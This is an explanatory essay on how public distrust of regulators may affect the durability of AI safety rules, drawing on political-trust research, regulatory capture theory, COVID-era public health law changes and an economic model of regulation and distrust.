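# How public distrust of regulators affects the durability of AI safety rules

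## What trust, capture and durability mean for AI rules

AI safety rules are binding or official requirements meant to limit the harm that artificial intelligence systems can do. They may require a company to test a model before release, publish its safety plans or report serious incidents. Most people in most surveyed countries want such rules, and many doubt that their government will enforce them well. Weingarten (2026) reported in *Most Americans say government regulates AI 'too little,' survey shows* that nearly two-thirds of US adults think government does "too little" to regulate AI. In Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If the two surveys are comparable, at least three in ten Americans hold both opinions.

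To ask whether that doubt shortens the life of a rule, one has to pull apart several ideas that ordinary speech runs together.

### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

The political scientists Citrin and Stoker, who reviewed survey research on political trust in 2018, describe trust with the formula "A trusts B to do X". For AI rules, A is a member of the public, B is the regulator (the public body that writes, applies or enforces a rule), and X is doing that work competently and in the public's interest. A person can trust a government to inspect meat but not AI models, so the standard American survey question, about trust in "the government in Washington", is a poor guide to what people think of a specialist AI office.

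Citrin and Stoker also distinguish mistrust, which is doubt about whether someone deserves trust, from distrust, which is a settled belief that they do not. Few surveys measure the two separately. A respondent with "not too much" confidence in AI regulation may be waiting to see how it goes or may have given up on it. A regulator's good record would presumably do more to win over someone who is still waiting.

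Whether a regulator is trustworthy does not depend on whether people trust it. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, counts a government as trustworthy if it keeps its promises, decides and enforces fairly, and delivers goods and services. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in her half of O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), looks for honesty, competence and reliability. Her warning example is Bernie Madoff, the American fraudster whose investors trusted him for almost two decades and would not have been helped by trusting him more.

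Legitimacy, in the descriptive sense, is the belief that a regulator has the right to decide and that people ought to obey it, even when they dislike the decision. Philosophers also use the word normatively, to mean that an authority actually has that right; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes the two senses. The descriptive sense matters more for durability, since people obey or resist according to what they believe. Levi argues that trustworthiness may be necessary for legitimacy but is never sufficient. People also need to accept the justification for who holds power and how they got it. Someone might think a federal AI office is honest and competent but still object that Congress never gave it the power to block a product.

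### Capture and the belief in capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or a rule serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding test for it. Anyone who alleges capture must give an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They must also show that the industry wanted the shift and did something that plausibly caused it. Evidence that a company had a motive or profited from a rule is not enough.

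People can suspect regulatory capture with little proof. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to adopt the railroads' point of view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one interested observer expected to happen.

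Perceived capture is the public's belief that capture has occurred, whether or not it has. Carpenter and Moss argue that this belief itself weakens trust in government and encourages fatalism. They observe that people who casually allege capture often want to abandon the rule or agency when repairing it might be enough. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. The case studies in their book partly support their view that much capture is probably weak, which would make abolition a poor default remedy.

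Capture can also make a rule more durable or less. In the 1970s, the economist George Stigler described industries that acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get a rule weakened or its enforcement relaxed. Large firms that have already paid to comply with a costly rule may want it to stay because it burdens newcomers. The economist W. Kip Viscusi gave this explanation for the stability of American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the obstacles to changing any American policy, or public support could explain the same stability. A rule's long life is therefore weak evidence that it is good or that the public trusts whoever enforces it.

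### Three complaints in one survey answer

People who tell a pollster that they lack confidence in AI regulation may think the regulator is incompetent, serves the companies, or serves the other party. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, has separate questions on whether politicians "know what they are doing" and whether "a few big interests" run the government. Pew asks only about regulating AI "effectively", so a doubtful answer could reflect any of the three complaints. Partisanship probably explains some of the doubt, since Democrats overtook Republicans as the more doubtful group between 2024 and 2026, as the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican.

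Different complaints about regulators lead to different political demands. A voter who thinks the regulator is incompetent might want to give it more engineers and a larger budget, or might want it to leave the subject alone. A voter who thinks the companies control the regulator may well want a tougher rule and a more independent enforcer, and would see repeal as another favor to the industry. Partisan distrust tends to shift from one party to the other when the presidency does. Citrin and Stoker show that Democrats trust the federal government more under Democratic presidents and Republicans more under Republican ones, and that this partisan gap has grown.

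Survey wording also affects the results. When the American National Election Studies asked whether government makes decisions "in a fair way" instead of whether it does "what is right", and also changed the answer options, the share of trusting answers was 6 to 7% lower. A headline figure for distrust is therefore a weak guide to whether people would turn against a particular rule.

### How a rule fails

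Durability is how long a rule stays in force with its content and enforcement intact. A legislature can repeal a rule, and an executive can revoke one, as presidents do with their predecessors' orders. A higher level of government can override the rules of a lower one, which lawyers call preemption. Officials can delay when a rule takes effect, and a court can suspend it or strike it down. A rule can also remain law while someone cuts its scope, budget or enforcement, which is called hollowing out. This is the hardest failure to see from outside, because the text of the law does not change.

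Preemption is hard to score because state rules fail, but the public may end up better or worse protected than before. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), but it would also require twice-yearly audits of leading AI developers (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A Senate draft would likewise override state laws and create a new duty of care for AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

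How easily a rule fails depends a good deal on its legal form.

| Legal form | Who can undo it | How |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | The sitting president; Congress; courts | The president signs a new order, with no vote. Congress can override the order by statute, and a court can block it. |
| US agency rule | The agency; Congress; courts | The agency normally proposes the change, takes public comments and gives reasons. Congress and the president can cancel a recent rule by joint resolution. A court can set it aside. |
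| US national statute | Congress; courts | Both chambers pass a repeal, which usually takes 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the president signs it. A court can strike down an unconstitutional statute. |
| US state law | The state legislature; Congress; courts | The state amends or repeals it. Congress preempts it. A court finds that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. |
| EU regulation | The EU's lawmaking bodies; the Court of Justice | The European Commission proposes a change, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt it. The Court can annul the regulation. |
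| Voluntary code | Each company that signed | The company withdraws, or simply stops doing what it promised. |

A new president can end an executive order on the first day in office. Repealing a national statute means getting past the filibuster, both chambers and the veto, and the party that passed it has reasons to defend it even when it works badly. According to Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies*, resisting repeal lets a party stay loyal to its own policy and denies its rival a win. The same obstacles make a statute hard to pass in the first place. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. With a Republican in the White House, neither party will find it easy to enact or repeal an AI law alone.

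Making a statute hard to repeal does little to ensure its enforcement, since a government can leave the statute in place and decline to staff the office that enforces it. Partly for this reason, scholars look beyond legal procedure. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish formal entrenchment, through the rules for enacting and repealing laws, from functional entrenchment, in which political actors protect a policy by other means, including the substance of what they enact. A related idea is policy feedback, in which a policy creates supporters or opponents who then affect its survival. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, urge analysts to ask before enactment whether a policy will reinforce or undermine itself in this way.

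### From distrust to repeal, link by link

The case that distrust endangers AI rules rests on a chain:

1. People distrust the regulator.
2. They therefore give its rules less support.
3. Those whom the rules bind comply less, or voters and politicians stop defending the rules.
4. Opponents repeal the rules, or the rules decay.

Each link can break separately.

Distrust may lower support for a policy because people use trust as a shortcut when the policy requires them to accept risk or sacrifice. Citrin and Stoker describe research with this finding, much of it by the political scientists Marc Hetherington and Thomas Rudolph. In one experiment on taxing pollution, some participants learned that other taxes would fall to compensate, and others that the government had promised this. Trusting people supported the tax equally in both cases, but mistrusting people supported it less when they had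 only a promise. An AI testing rule, however, requires almost nothing of ordinary citizens, so trust may have less effect on their support for it. Causation can also run the other way, since people who dislike a policy come to trust the government less.

*Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) offers the best-developed model of how trust leads to compliance. In this model, citizens judge whether the government is trustworthy, based on its leaders' motives, administrative competence and performance, and separately whether its procedures are fair. Both judgments contribute to a felt duty to obey, which leads people to comply. Interviews with 23,151 people in 18 African countries in 2005 provided considerable evidence that those who saw government as trustworthy and fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department.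 However, the survey measured stated willingness to obey, which is not the same as actual compliance.

The other way distrust could affect a rule's durability is by changing people's willingness to defend it politically, though it is unclear whether distrust would make them more or less willing. They might give up on the rule, or they might watch its opponents more closely. Citrin and Stoker judge that the evidence increasingly favours the view that mistrust draws people into politics. Even then, public support doesn't guarantee that a rule survives, nor does its absence guarantee repeal. Obstacles to repeal can keep an unpopular statute in force for decades, and a well-organised industry can defeat a popular one.

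### Who has to obey

Most research on trust and compliance concerns demands that governments make of very large numbers of people. Levi calls tax payment "quasi-voluntary". The law requires it, but no tax office can check everyone, so people who pay do so partly from confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. Vaccination campaigns face a similar problem, since a million people who distrust the health authority may each decide against the vaccine.

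The strictest AI safety rules bind a handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. According to Tech Times, the audits in the House draft would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Some AI rules also cover employers or hospitals that use the systems, but members of the public have no testing duties, so thinking the regulator is hopeless can't lead them to neglect any. Four companies are also few enough for a competent regulator to examine one by one.

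Public distrust could still affect company behaviour indirectly. Managers who expect a rule to lose its political backing have less reason to invest in complying with it. Levi finds that citizens comply more readily when they believe the government will catch those who do not. The same may be true of developers, since one that expects its rivals to skip safety tests has a commercial reason to skip them too. But opinion polls do not measure what a few executives and their lawyers believe about enforcement. For frontier AI rules, then, the public matters chiefly as a political defender, so the argument depends mostly on the less well-documented of its two branches.

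There are four competing views on how public distrust of regulators affects the durability of AI rules. The first is that rules survive only if the public trusts those who enforce them. The second is that distrust makes rules more durable, because it leads people to demand them and resist attempts to drop them. The third is that public trust matters little compared with organised interests and changes of government. The fourth is that much of the distrust is deserved, so regulators should improve their conduct before trying to change the public's attitude.

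## The view that rules last only if the public trusts the regulator

Political scientists held this view long before AI rules existed. David Easton argued in 1975 that no government of a modern mass society could carry out its decisions without trust, and that few political systems could survive long without it. Devine (2024), in *Does Political Trust Matter*, quotes Easton and notes that scholars had gathered little systematic evidence for such claims in the decades since. The modern version of the argument comes mostly from the psychologist Tom Tyler and the political scientists Margaret Levi and Marc Hetherington.

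### Fair procedure, consent and sacrifice

Tyler studies procedural justice, which is people's own judgement of whether an authority makes decisions fairly and treats them fairly. Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova (2023), in *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system*, list the four norms in his account:

- **Voice:** people affected by a decision can take part in making it.
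- **Neutrality:** the decision-maker is honest and unprejudiced.
- **Respect:** the decision-maker treats people politely.
- **Trustworthy motives:** the decision-maker cares about the people affected and takes their interests into account.

An AI regulator might try to meet these norms by inviting public comment before it sets a test, holding every developer to the same standard, answering complaints civilly and showing that it does not work for the companies.

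The theory began with courtrooms in the 1970s, when John Thibaut and Laurens Walker proposed that litigants should control how their case is presented while a third party decides it. In a podcast from the University of Virginia School of Law, Tyler said that the two might not recognise the field today, because it now gives so much weight to dignity and to whether people believe an authority is sincere. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy* supports that shift, finding that courts gained more legitimacy when people thought judges were trustworthy and concerned about the public than when people thought judges let them have their say and decided neutrally. If the same holds for AI, a public consultation may win a regulator less acceptance than convincing people that its officials care about the public. But most people will never deal with an AI regulator, so it will have few chances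 to convince them.

Tyler's theory also covers whether people will let an authority have power. Sunshine and Tyler, in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, surveyed New Yorkers about the police and compared legitimacy with practical considerations, such as the risk of getting caught and how well the police fight crime. Legitimacy strongly influenced how people responded to the police, and it came mainly from fair procedure. One response they measured was willingness to support policies that empower the police, which is the closest this research comes to measuring support for keeping a regulator's powers in place.

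In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), Levi examines more than two hundred years of military service policy in six democracies. She argues that citizens give "contingent consent", meaning that they are more likely to comply when they think the government makes and carries out its decisions fairly and when they believe other citizens are doing their share. A man who thinks the draft board is honest may still refuse to serve if his neighbours are buying their way out. In *Trustworthy Government* (2022), Levi gives some groups' reaction to COVID-19 safety requirements as a recent example of what happens when a government lacks public confidence.

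Hetherington made the boldest claim about policy, arguing in *Why Trust Matters* (2005) that declining trust had played "the central role in the demise of progressive public policy". Support for a programme should depend more on trust among people who make sacrifices for it without benefiting, because they have to take the government's word that it does some good, while beneficiaries can judge it by what they receive. As Devine explains, the sacrifice can be material, such as a higher tax, or ideological, as when someone who dislikes big government supports a new public programme. Later researchers added that trust should matter more for policies that people care about and for policies whose benefits take a long time to arrive.

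### The argument applied to AI

Applied to AI safety rules, the argument runs as follows:

1. The costs of a rule appear early, as delayed products, compliance bills and perhaps ground lost to foreign rivals.
2. Its benefit is harm that does not happen, which people cannot observe.
3. People who cannot observe a benefit must rely on the regulator's word that it exists.
4. People who distrust the regulator discount its word. They see the costs without the benefit, and support the rule less.
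5. Politicians can weaken or repeal a rule with little public support at little cost to themselves.
6. A rule will therefore last only if the public trusts its regulator.

AI rules look most vulnerable on the second premise. Suppose a mandatory test leads a developer to fix a model that would have helped someone make a dangerous pathogen. Nobody falls ill, and a critic can truthfully say the rule has cost millions and no such attack has ever happened. Seat-belt laws are easier to defend because anyone can compare road deaths before and after they took effect.

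The third premise is weaker than it looks, because people might believe independent scientists, or their own experience of an AI accident, without believing the regulator. The fourth depends on who pays, and testing a frontier model costs most citizens nothing directly. Trust might still matter a good deal to voters who dislike regulation in general but make an exception for AI. They are compromising their ideology, and their support could be fragile if they come to distrust the regulator.

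The conclusion is also too strong. The premises support the weaker claim that distrust makes a rule more likely to fail, other things being equal, and that claim can be tested against the evidence.

### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. For the broadest one on this subject, Devine screened 9,139 papers and kept 61, which reported 329 coefficients from more than 3.6 million observations. An earlier meta-analysis, *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023), pooled 426 effects from 67 studies, with nearly 1.5 million observations.

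Both report their results as correlations, in most cases after allowing for other differences between people. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The third column of the table shows roughly how often, in 100 randomly chosen pairs of people, the more trusting person would also score higher on the outcome. A correlation of 0 would give 50. These estimates assume that both traits follow a bell curve.

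| Outcome | Correlation with trust | Times in 100 that the more trusting person scores higher | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic compliance and related attitudes | 0.13 | 54 | Devine |
| Support for environmental policy | 0.09 | 53 | Devine |
| Support for public spending | 0.06 | 52 | Devine |
| Voting for challenger parties | −0.05 | 48 | Devine |
| Protest and other informal participation | 0.01 | 50 | Devine |
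| Compliance with pandemic measures | 0.11 | 53 | Devine and colleagues |
| Vaccination | 0.10 | 53 | Devine and colleagues |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | −0.23 | 43 | Devine and colleagues |

These relationships are modest. Devine cites a guideline from economics under which such correlations are small below 0.07 and large above 0.33, and he notes that political science rarely finds large effects. The figure for pandemic compliance is about the same as another meta-analysis's estimate of how far terrorist attacks shift public opinion in a conservative direction. The two estimates for compliance are not independent, since both draw on research from the pandemic and probably share some studies.

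Citrin and Stoker judged that mistrust increasingly draws people into politics. But Devine found no relationship between trust and informal participation such as protest, and trusting people were slightly more likely to vote. He concludes that people who lose trust tend to withdraw. If he is right, when the public loses trust in a rule, some of the people who might have defended it drop out of politics.

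It also matters whom people trust. In the COVID-19 studies, trust in public health authorities had a correlation of 0.18 with vaccination, but its correlation of 0.06 with compliance was not statistically significant. Trust in government was more strongly correlated with compliance (0.12) than with vaccination (0.07). In the United States, people who trusted President Trump were less likely to comply or get vaccinated, while people who trusted other institutions were generally more likely to do both. Devine and colleagues infer that the effect of trust depends partly on what the trusted person recommends. If a popular president opposed a rule requiring AI testing, public trust in the president could therefore weaken support for the rule.

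The correlation between trust and compliance also varied by region. It was 0.34 in North America and 0.15 in Europe, and was not significant elsewhere. The researchers could not explain the gap but suggest that the politicisation of health guidance may have contributed. American AI rules might depend on trust more than these global averages imply, or the high North American figure might partly reflect party loyalty.

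The numbers are much larger in research on procedural justice. Gulevich and colleagues pooled 69 samples with 50,814 respondents and found a correlation of about 0.43 between seeing political authorities as fair and having favourable attitudes to them, their institutions or their decisions. In the table's terms, that is 64 times in 100. In one study they describe, people who thought the managers of Sweden's state-owned railway company had acted fairly were more likely to agree with their decision to build new infrastructure.

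The larger number should be discounted somewhat, because the meta-analysis measured attitudes such as approval and trust, and someone who already likes a government will probably rate its procedures as fair. Results also varied enormously between studies. The correlation was about 0.51 for attitudes to institutions or the political system as a whole but 0.40 for particular rules, plans and decisions, which are closer to an AI safety rule. The meta-analysis also appears to include the African survey that Levi, Sacks and Tyler used to test their own model, so not all of its evidence is new. Cross-country research supplied 23,151 of its respondents, almost half of the total and exactly the number in that survey.

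### Does trust cause the support?

About 77% of the data in Devine's meta-analysis comes from surveys that measured trust and the outcome at the same time. Another 17% comes from panel studies, which follow the same people or places over time, and only 6% from experiments. Researchers cannot rule out from a one-off survey that support for a policy produces trust, or that something else produces both. Devine gives the example of right-leaning people who trust government less and also want it to spend less.

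Devine reports, reassuringly, that the average correlation was nearly the same in the one-off surveys (0.077) as in the other studies (0.073). But most of those other studies are panel studies, which are better at showing what came first but cannot rule out other causes. Some of the stronger designs give the theory less support. The weak or null results he cites include Kyle Peyton's randomised survey experiments on redistribution and a 2022 study by Goubin and Kumlin, in which trust explained differences in policy preferences between people but not changes in the same person's preferences over time. If that pattern is general, a scandal that damaged an AI regulator's reputation might do little to change anyone's mind about the rules.

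The case that trust causes compliance is somewhat stronger. Devine and colleagues argue that trust is more likely to lead people to get vaccinated than vaccination is to make them trusting. But almost all of their data is self-reported, and people who trust the government may also be more inclined to say they followed its instructions.

Even if the correlation between trust and policy support were entirely causal, the effect would be small for most policies. For environmental policy, the correlation is 0.09. If everyone's trust fell by one standard deviation, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the bottom sixth, support would drop from 50% to roughly 46%. That is too little to doom a popular rule, though it could decide a close vote.

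### The powers that states took from health officials

The best real-world example for this view is American public health after 2020. In *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024*, Melchinger, Omer and Malik (2025) found that confidence in every health body they asked about fell between February 2020 and June 2022. The largest drop, 26%, was for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency. During the same period, legislators in every state proposed bills to curb the powers officials use against infectious disease.

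Between 21 and 26 states limited public health powers, depending on which laws are counted. Kaiser Health News' *Most states have cut back public health powers amid pandemic* (2021) found at least 26 that had passed laws permanently weakening public health authority. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) at Temple University counted 1,531 bills on emergency health authority between January 2021 and May 2022, 191 of which became law. Sixty-five laws in 25 states limited emergency authority, while 17 laws in 12 states strengthened public health. Moran-McCabe and Baumle (2022), in *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders*, counted only laws in effect that restrict emergency orders by state executives and found them in 21 states.

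According to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2022), one of these laws restricted how long emergency orders could last in Utah, and another required elected officials in North Dakota to approve some actions by health officers. Idaho let county commissioners veto countywide health orders. Tennessee stopped its governor and health officials from requiring COVID-19 vaccination, and Arkansas banned most mask mandates, although a judge blocked that law. Montana barred employers from requiring any vaccine and severely limited quarantine and isolation powers, which are also used against measles.

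Public cooperation also fell in one Indiana county after its health officer lost formal power. The state legislature had overridden the governor's veto to let county commissioners review public health orders. David Welsh, the health officer in rural Ripley County, told Kaiser Health News that people immediately stopped calling to report violations.

Pennsylvania voters in 2021 became the first in the country to curb their governor's emergency powers, according to *Pennsylvania voters impose new limits on governor's powers* (Levy and Rubinkam, 2021). The amendments to the state constitution limit a disaster declaration to 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and let a simple majority of legislators end one at any time. Just under 52% voted in favour, with about a quarter of registered voters taking part (Spotlight PA, 2021). In a vote that close, even the modest effects in the meta-analyses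 could have changed the outcome.

### Distrust or party?

There is direct evidence that distrust played some part in these laws. The Network for Public Health Law's *Proposed Limits on Public Health Authority* (2021) attributed them to "dissatisfaction and anger at perceived overreaches" by governors and health officials. Trent Garner, a Republican state senator who co-sponsored the Arkansas ban, said it was time to take power away from "the so-called experts".

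The anger extended beyond one party's loyal voters. Topazian, McGinty and colleagues (2022), in *US Adults’ Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials*, surveyed 1,086 adults in late 2020 and again in mid-2021. The share who thought that business closures justified harassing health officials rose from 20% to 25%, and the share who thought closures justified threats rose from 15% to 21%. Negative views increased among political independents and among people who trusted science most. These people are unlikely to have been rejecting expertise as a whole. They may have objected to how officials used their power, the kind of complaint Tyler's theory predicts.

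The evidence for a partisan explanation is at least as good. In *Factors limiting US public health emergency authority during COVID‐19*, Zhang, Warner and Meredith (2023) compared all 50 states and found that those under unified Republican control were more likely to limit emergency powers, while those with more professional legislatures were less likely to do so. They concluded that the limits had more to do with politicisation and rivalry between governors and legislatures than with pushback against the COVID-19 response. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a corporate-backed conservative group, also promoted a model bill for such limits that appears to have inspired dozens of state bills.

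Zhang and colleagues did not include public trust among the state characteristics they compared, so their study does not settle whether rules need it to last. The study counts against the idea that the strictest states provoked the biggest backlash, but voters' distrust could still have contributed to the backlash through the Republican party. In Florida, party and distrust were hard to separate, and by one account politicians helped create the distrust they later acted on. A state legislator interviewed for *Navigating distrust and competing priorities during the COVID-19 pandemic* said that Republican antagonism towards the CDC predated the pandemic and grew during it, with the party seeking to "invalidate" the agency.

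A later survey weakens the case that the laws simply reflected public opinion. SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues (2024), in *Americans' support for future pandemic policies*, asked 1,017 adults about a future pandemic like COVID-19. Some 71% said they would probably support mask requirements in shops and businesses, and 64% would support requiring health workers to get vaccinated. Yet 83% worried that political interests would shape future policies, and 82% worried about the influence of drug companies and other big businesses. At least 53% must therefore have supported a mask requirement while worrying about business influence. Contrary to the fourth premise, people can evidently perceive capture and still support strict rules. The survey described a hypothetical emergency, though, and people may be less willing to accept a real order that closes their children's school.

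At most, the episode shows that distrust gave legislators a receptive audience for limits that many of them also had partisan reasons to pass. But it also shows that trust can recover while the law stays the same, a danger the correlations do not capture. Melchinger and colleagues found that confidence in local health departments rose by 19% between 2022 and 2024, but higher confidence does not by itself restore a department's lost powers. In 2021, a 1989 law still prevented Oregon from requiring health workers to get vaccinated. Wayne Fawbush, one of the law's sponsors, said he would not have pushed it through if he had known what would follow. A few years of distrust could likewise strip an AI regulator of powers that it would struggle to win back.

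### From mask orders to model tests

During the pandemic, health orders required people to cover their faces, close their shops and keep their children at home. Devine treats the pandemic as a "most likely" case for finding that trust affects compliance, because these orders imposed large personal burdens quickly and with uncertain benefits. If the correlation between trust and compliance is only about 0.1 in that case, it should be weaker for a rule that requires a few companies to test their models.

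Devine's data covers individuals and, in a few cases, whole countries, so it does not show whether a frontier developer complies less when the public distrusts the regulator.

Some AI rules affect the public directly. A law might make adults prove their age before using a chatbot, or stop an assistant from answering certain medical or chemical questions. Users would notice these restrictions every day and would have to take the regulator's word that they prevent harm. Such rules resemble a mask order much more than a developer's test report does. Public distrust is most likely to shorten the life of rules like these, in the way that Tyler, Levi and Hetherington would predict.

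## The view that distrust makes the public demand rules and keep them

Many of the Americans who worried about business influence over pandemic policy also supported mask requirements. Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) offer an economic theory in *Regulation and Distrust* that explains how someone could hold both opinions. They argue that people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention because they trust businesses even less than they trust the government. These people would rather have a corrupt inspector who stops some polluters than no inspector at all.

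### How the model works

The model is a simplified society in which events happen in this order:

1. Each person becomes either "civic" or "uncivic", a choice that the economists attribute mainly to families.
2. Each person learns how much they could produce as an entrepreneur. The amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Routine work produces 0 and harms nobody.
3. People vote on whether entrepreneurs will need official permission to start a business.
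4. If they vote for the rule, officials decide who gets permission. Otherwise everyone becomes an entrepreneur.

Civic entrepreneurs harm nobody. An uncivic entrepreneur pollutes, cheats or sells dangerous goods, and the damage is greater than anything an entrepreneur could produce.

Officials come from the same population as everyone else and cannot tell which applicants are civic. Civic officials refuse everyone because the possible damage is so large. Uncivic officials sell permission for 0.5, the most profitable bribe, because a higher one would drive away too many applicants. Civic entrepreneurs refuse to pay, so the only people who get into business are uncivic entrepreneurs who can produce more than 0.5 and happen to meet an uncivic official.

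The rule therefore keeps out every harmless entrepreneur and admits only harmful ones. It can still be worth having, because fewer harmful entrepreneurs enter than would without it.

Let α be the share of people who are civic and e the damage that each uncivic entrepreneur does. Leaving out a tiny productivity bonus for civic entrepreneurs, society's output minus the damage is:

- without the rule: A = 1/2 − (1 − α)e
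- with the rule: R = (1 − α)²/2 × (3/4 − e)

In the first formula, 1/2 is average output and (1 − α)e is the total damage. In the second, (1 − α)² is the chance that the applicant and the official are both uncivic. Half of those applicants can afford the bribe, and they produce 3/4 on average.

The table gives the results for e = 2. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real economy.

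| Share of people who are civic | Result without the rule | Result with the rule | Better for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | No rule |
| 90% | 0.30 | −0.01 | No rule |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 | Rule |
| 20% | −1.10 | −0.40 | Rule |
| 0% | −1.50 | −0.625 | Rule |

In this example, society is better off with the rule whenever fewer than about 73% of people are civic.

The economists assume that voters choose whichever policy is better for society, but they reach the same main conclusion with simple majority voting. In the bottom row of the table, even selfish voters would support the rule. Without the rule, the most productive entrepreneur makes 1 but suffers 2 in damage from everyone else, a net loss of 1. With it, that entrepreneur still makes 1 but pays a bribe of 0.5, collects 0.25 on average in bribes as an official, and suffers only 1 in damage, for a net loss of 0.25.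 Everyone else gains from the rule too, although they all know that officials will sell permission. They would prefer an even stricter rule, since a ban that nobody could bribe their way around would reduce the loss to zero.

The top and bottom rows are the model's two equilibria, or self-sustaining situations. When everyone is civic, nobody needs the rule, and civic people do slightly better because of their productivity bonus. When nobody is civic, society adopts the rule. An honest person can then neither start a business nor collect bribes, and in the example ends up 0.375 worse off than a dishonest one. Families therefore keep raising uncivic children, and society keeps needing the rule. The model's closest result to a claim about durability is that the rule lasts because it encourages the dishonesty that makes it necessary.

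### What the surveys found

Aghion and colleagues first compared up to 57 countries using the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll in which people say whether most others can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful. In countries where more people choose caution, opening a business legally takes more steps. Distrust accounts for about a third of the variation in the number of steps and about a tenth of the variation in how rigid employment law is. Countries where people are more distrustful of companies or of civil servants also have heavier regulation. The pattern disappears among poor countries, partly because several formerly communist ones combined high distrust with light regulation.

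A pattern across countries cannot show that distrust came first, and the economists call their evidence consistent with that conclusion, "if not proving" it. When they also compared individuals within the same country, people with no confidence in major companies were more inclined to say the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, but having no confidence in civil servants made almost no difference.

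Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, tested the theory on more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries and found that confidence in companies mattered much more than confidence in the state. The table compares the results. A positive number means that more distrustful people wanted more government control.

| Study and outcome | Distrust of companies | Distrust of government |
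|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues: government should take more responsibility (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.20 | +0.03 (civil servants; not significant) |
| Aghion and colleagues: preference for a planned economy, in formerly communist countries | +7.8 percentage points (foreign companies) | +3.2 percentage points |
| Pitlik and Kouba: support for government intervention (scale of 0 to 1) | +0.09 | −0.02 (weak evidence) |

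These effects are small, like most in the research on trust and compliance. They also contradict the simplest version of the theory, in which distrust of any kind raises demand for rules. Pitlik and Kouba found that, among people who distrusted strangers, those with more confidence in companies than in the state wanted less intervention than those with more confidence in the state.

Distrust of government may have little effect on demand for regulation because people weigh a bad regulator against worse companies, as the model assumes. Or people may not think about the regulator's failings when they decide whether they want a rule. Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government...*, favours the second explanation. He pooled regressions from many countries and found that only confidence in companies affected demand for regulation. He argues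 that both kinds of confidence should matter if people were weighing companies against government. He suggests that people instead compare real markets with an ideal government, a mistake economists call the nirvana fallacy.

The two explanations have different implications for durability. Someone who already assumes the regulator is corrupt has little reason to abandon its rules after a scandal, but someone who has never considered how it might fail could be easier for the rules' opponents to win over.

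### What happened when communist controls ended

The transition from socialism is the paper's nearest equivalent to a repeal. Around 1990, governments in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union gave up most of their control over business in societies where people already distrusted one another. The model predicts that corruption would then rise and people would want some of the old controls back.

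The surveys mostly support this. In 2006, 81% of households in formerly communist countries said corruption had increased since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose by 7.7 percentage points more in these countries than in the established market economies. People in the formerly communist countries also turned more sharply against competition, and their distrust of civil servants grew by about 12 points more. However, their distrust of companies and of other people did not grow significantly more than elsewhere, so the evidence that ending the controls damaged trust in general is weaker.

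Aghion and colleagues report that the transition itself explained these changes much better than unemployment, growth and inequality did. Economic collapse could still explain some of them, since people who have lost their jobs may well want the state to step in. The economists also report that distrust of other people rose more among the young than among the old, which is hard to explain as nostalgia for communism. Yet the old, who were more trusting, were also keener on government ownership of business. The economists' explanation is that retired people had little to gain from the new markets but still suffered from dishonest businesses.

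If AI resembles this case, repealing safety rules while people distrust the companies would increase demand for new ones. But demand did not bring the old controls back in the formerly communist countries, which stood out for their light regulation despite high distrust. The economists reply that these countries had not yet reached equilibrium. That may be right, but the theory offers a rule's supporters little comfort if public demand might take decades to have its effect.

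### From entrepreneurs to AI developers

In an AI version of Aghion and colleagues' model, frontier developers take the place of the entrepreneurs, and the damage might be an AI-assisted cyberattack. Officials might go easy on a company that lobbies them or might one day hire them, instead of demanding bribes. A voter who expects this of an AI regulator can still prefer it to no regulator if they think unregulated developers would do more damage.

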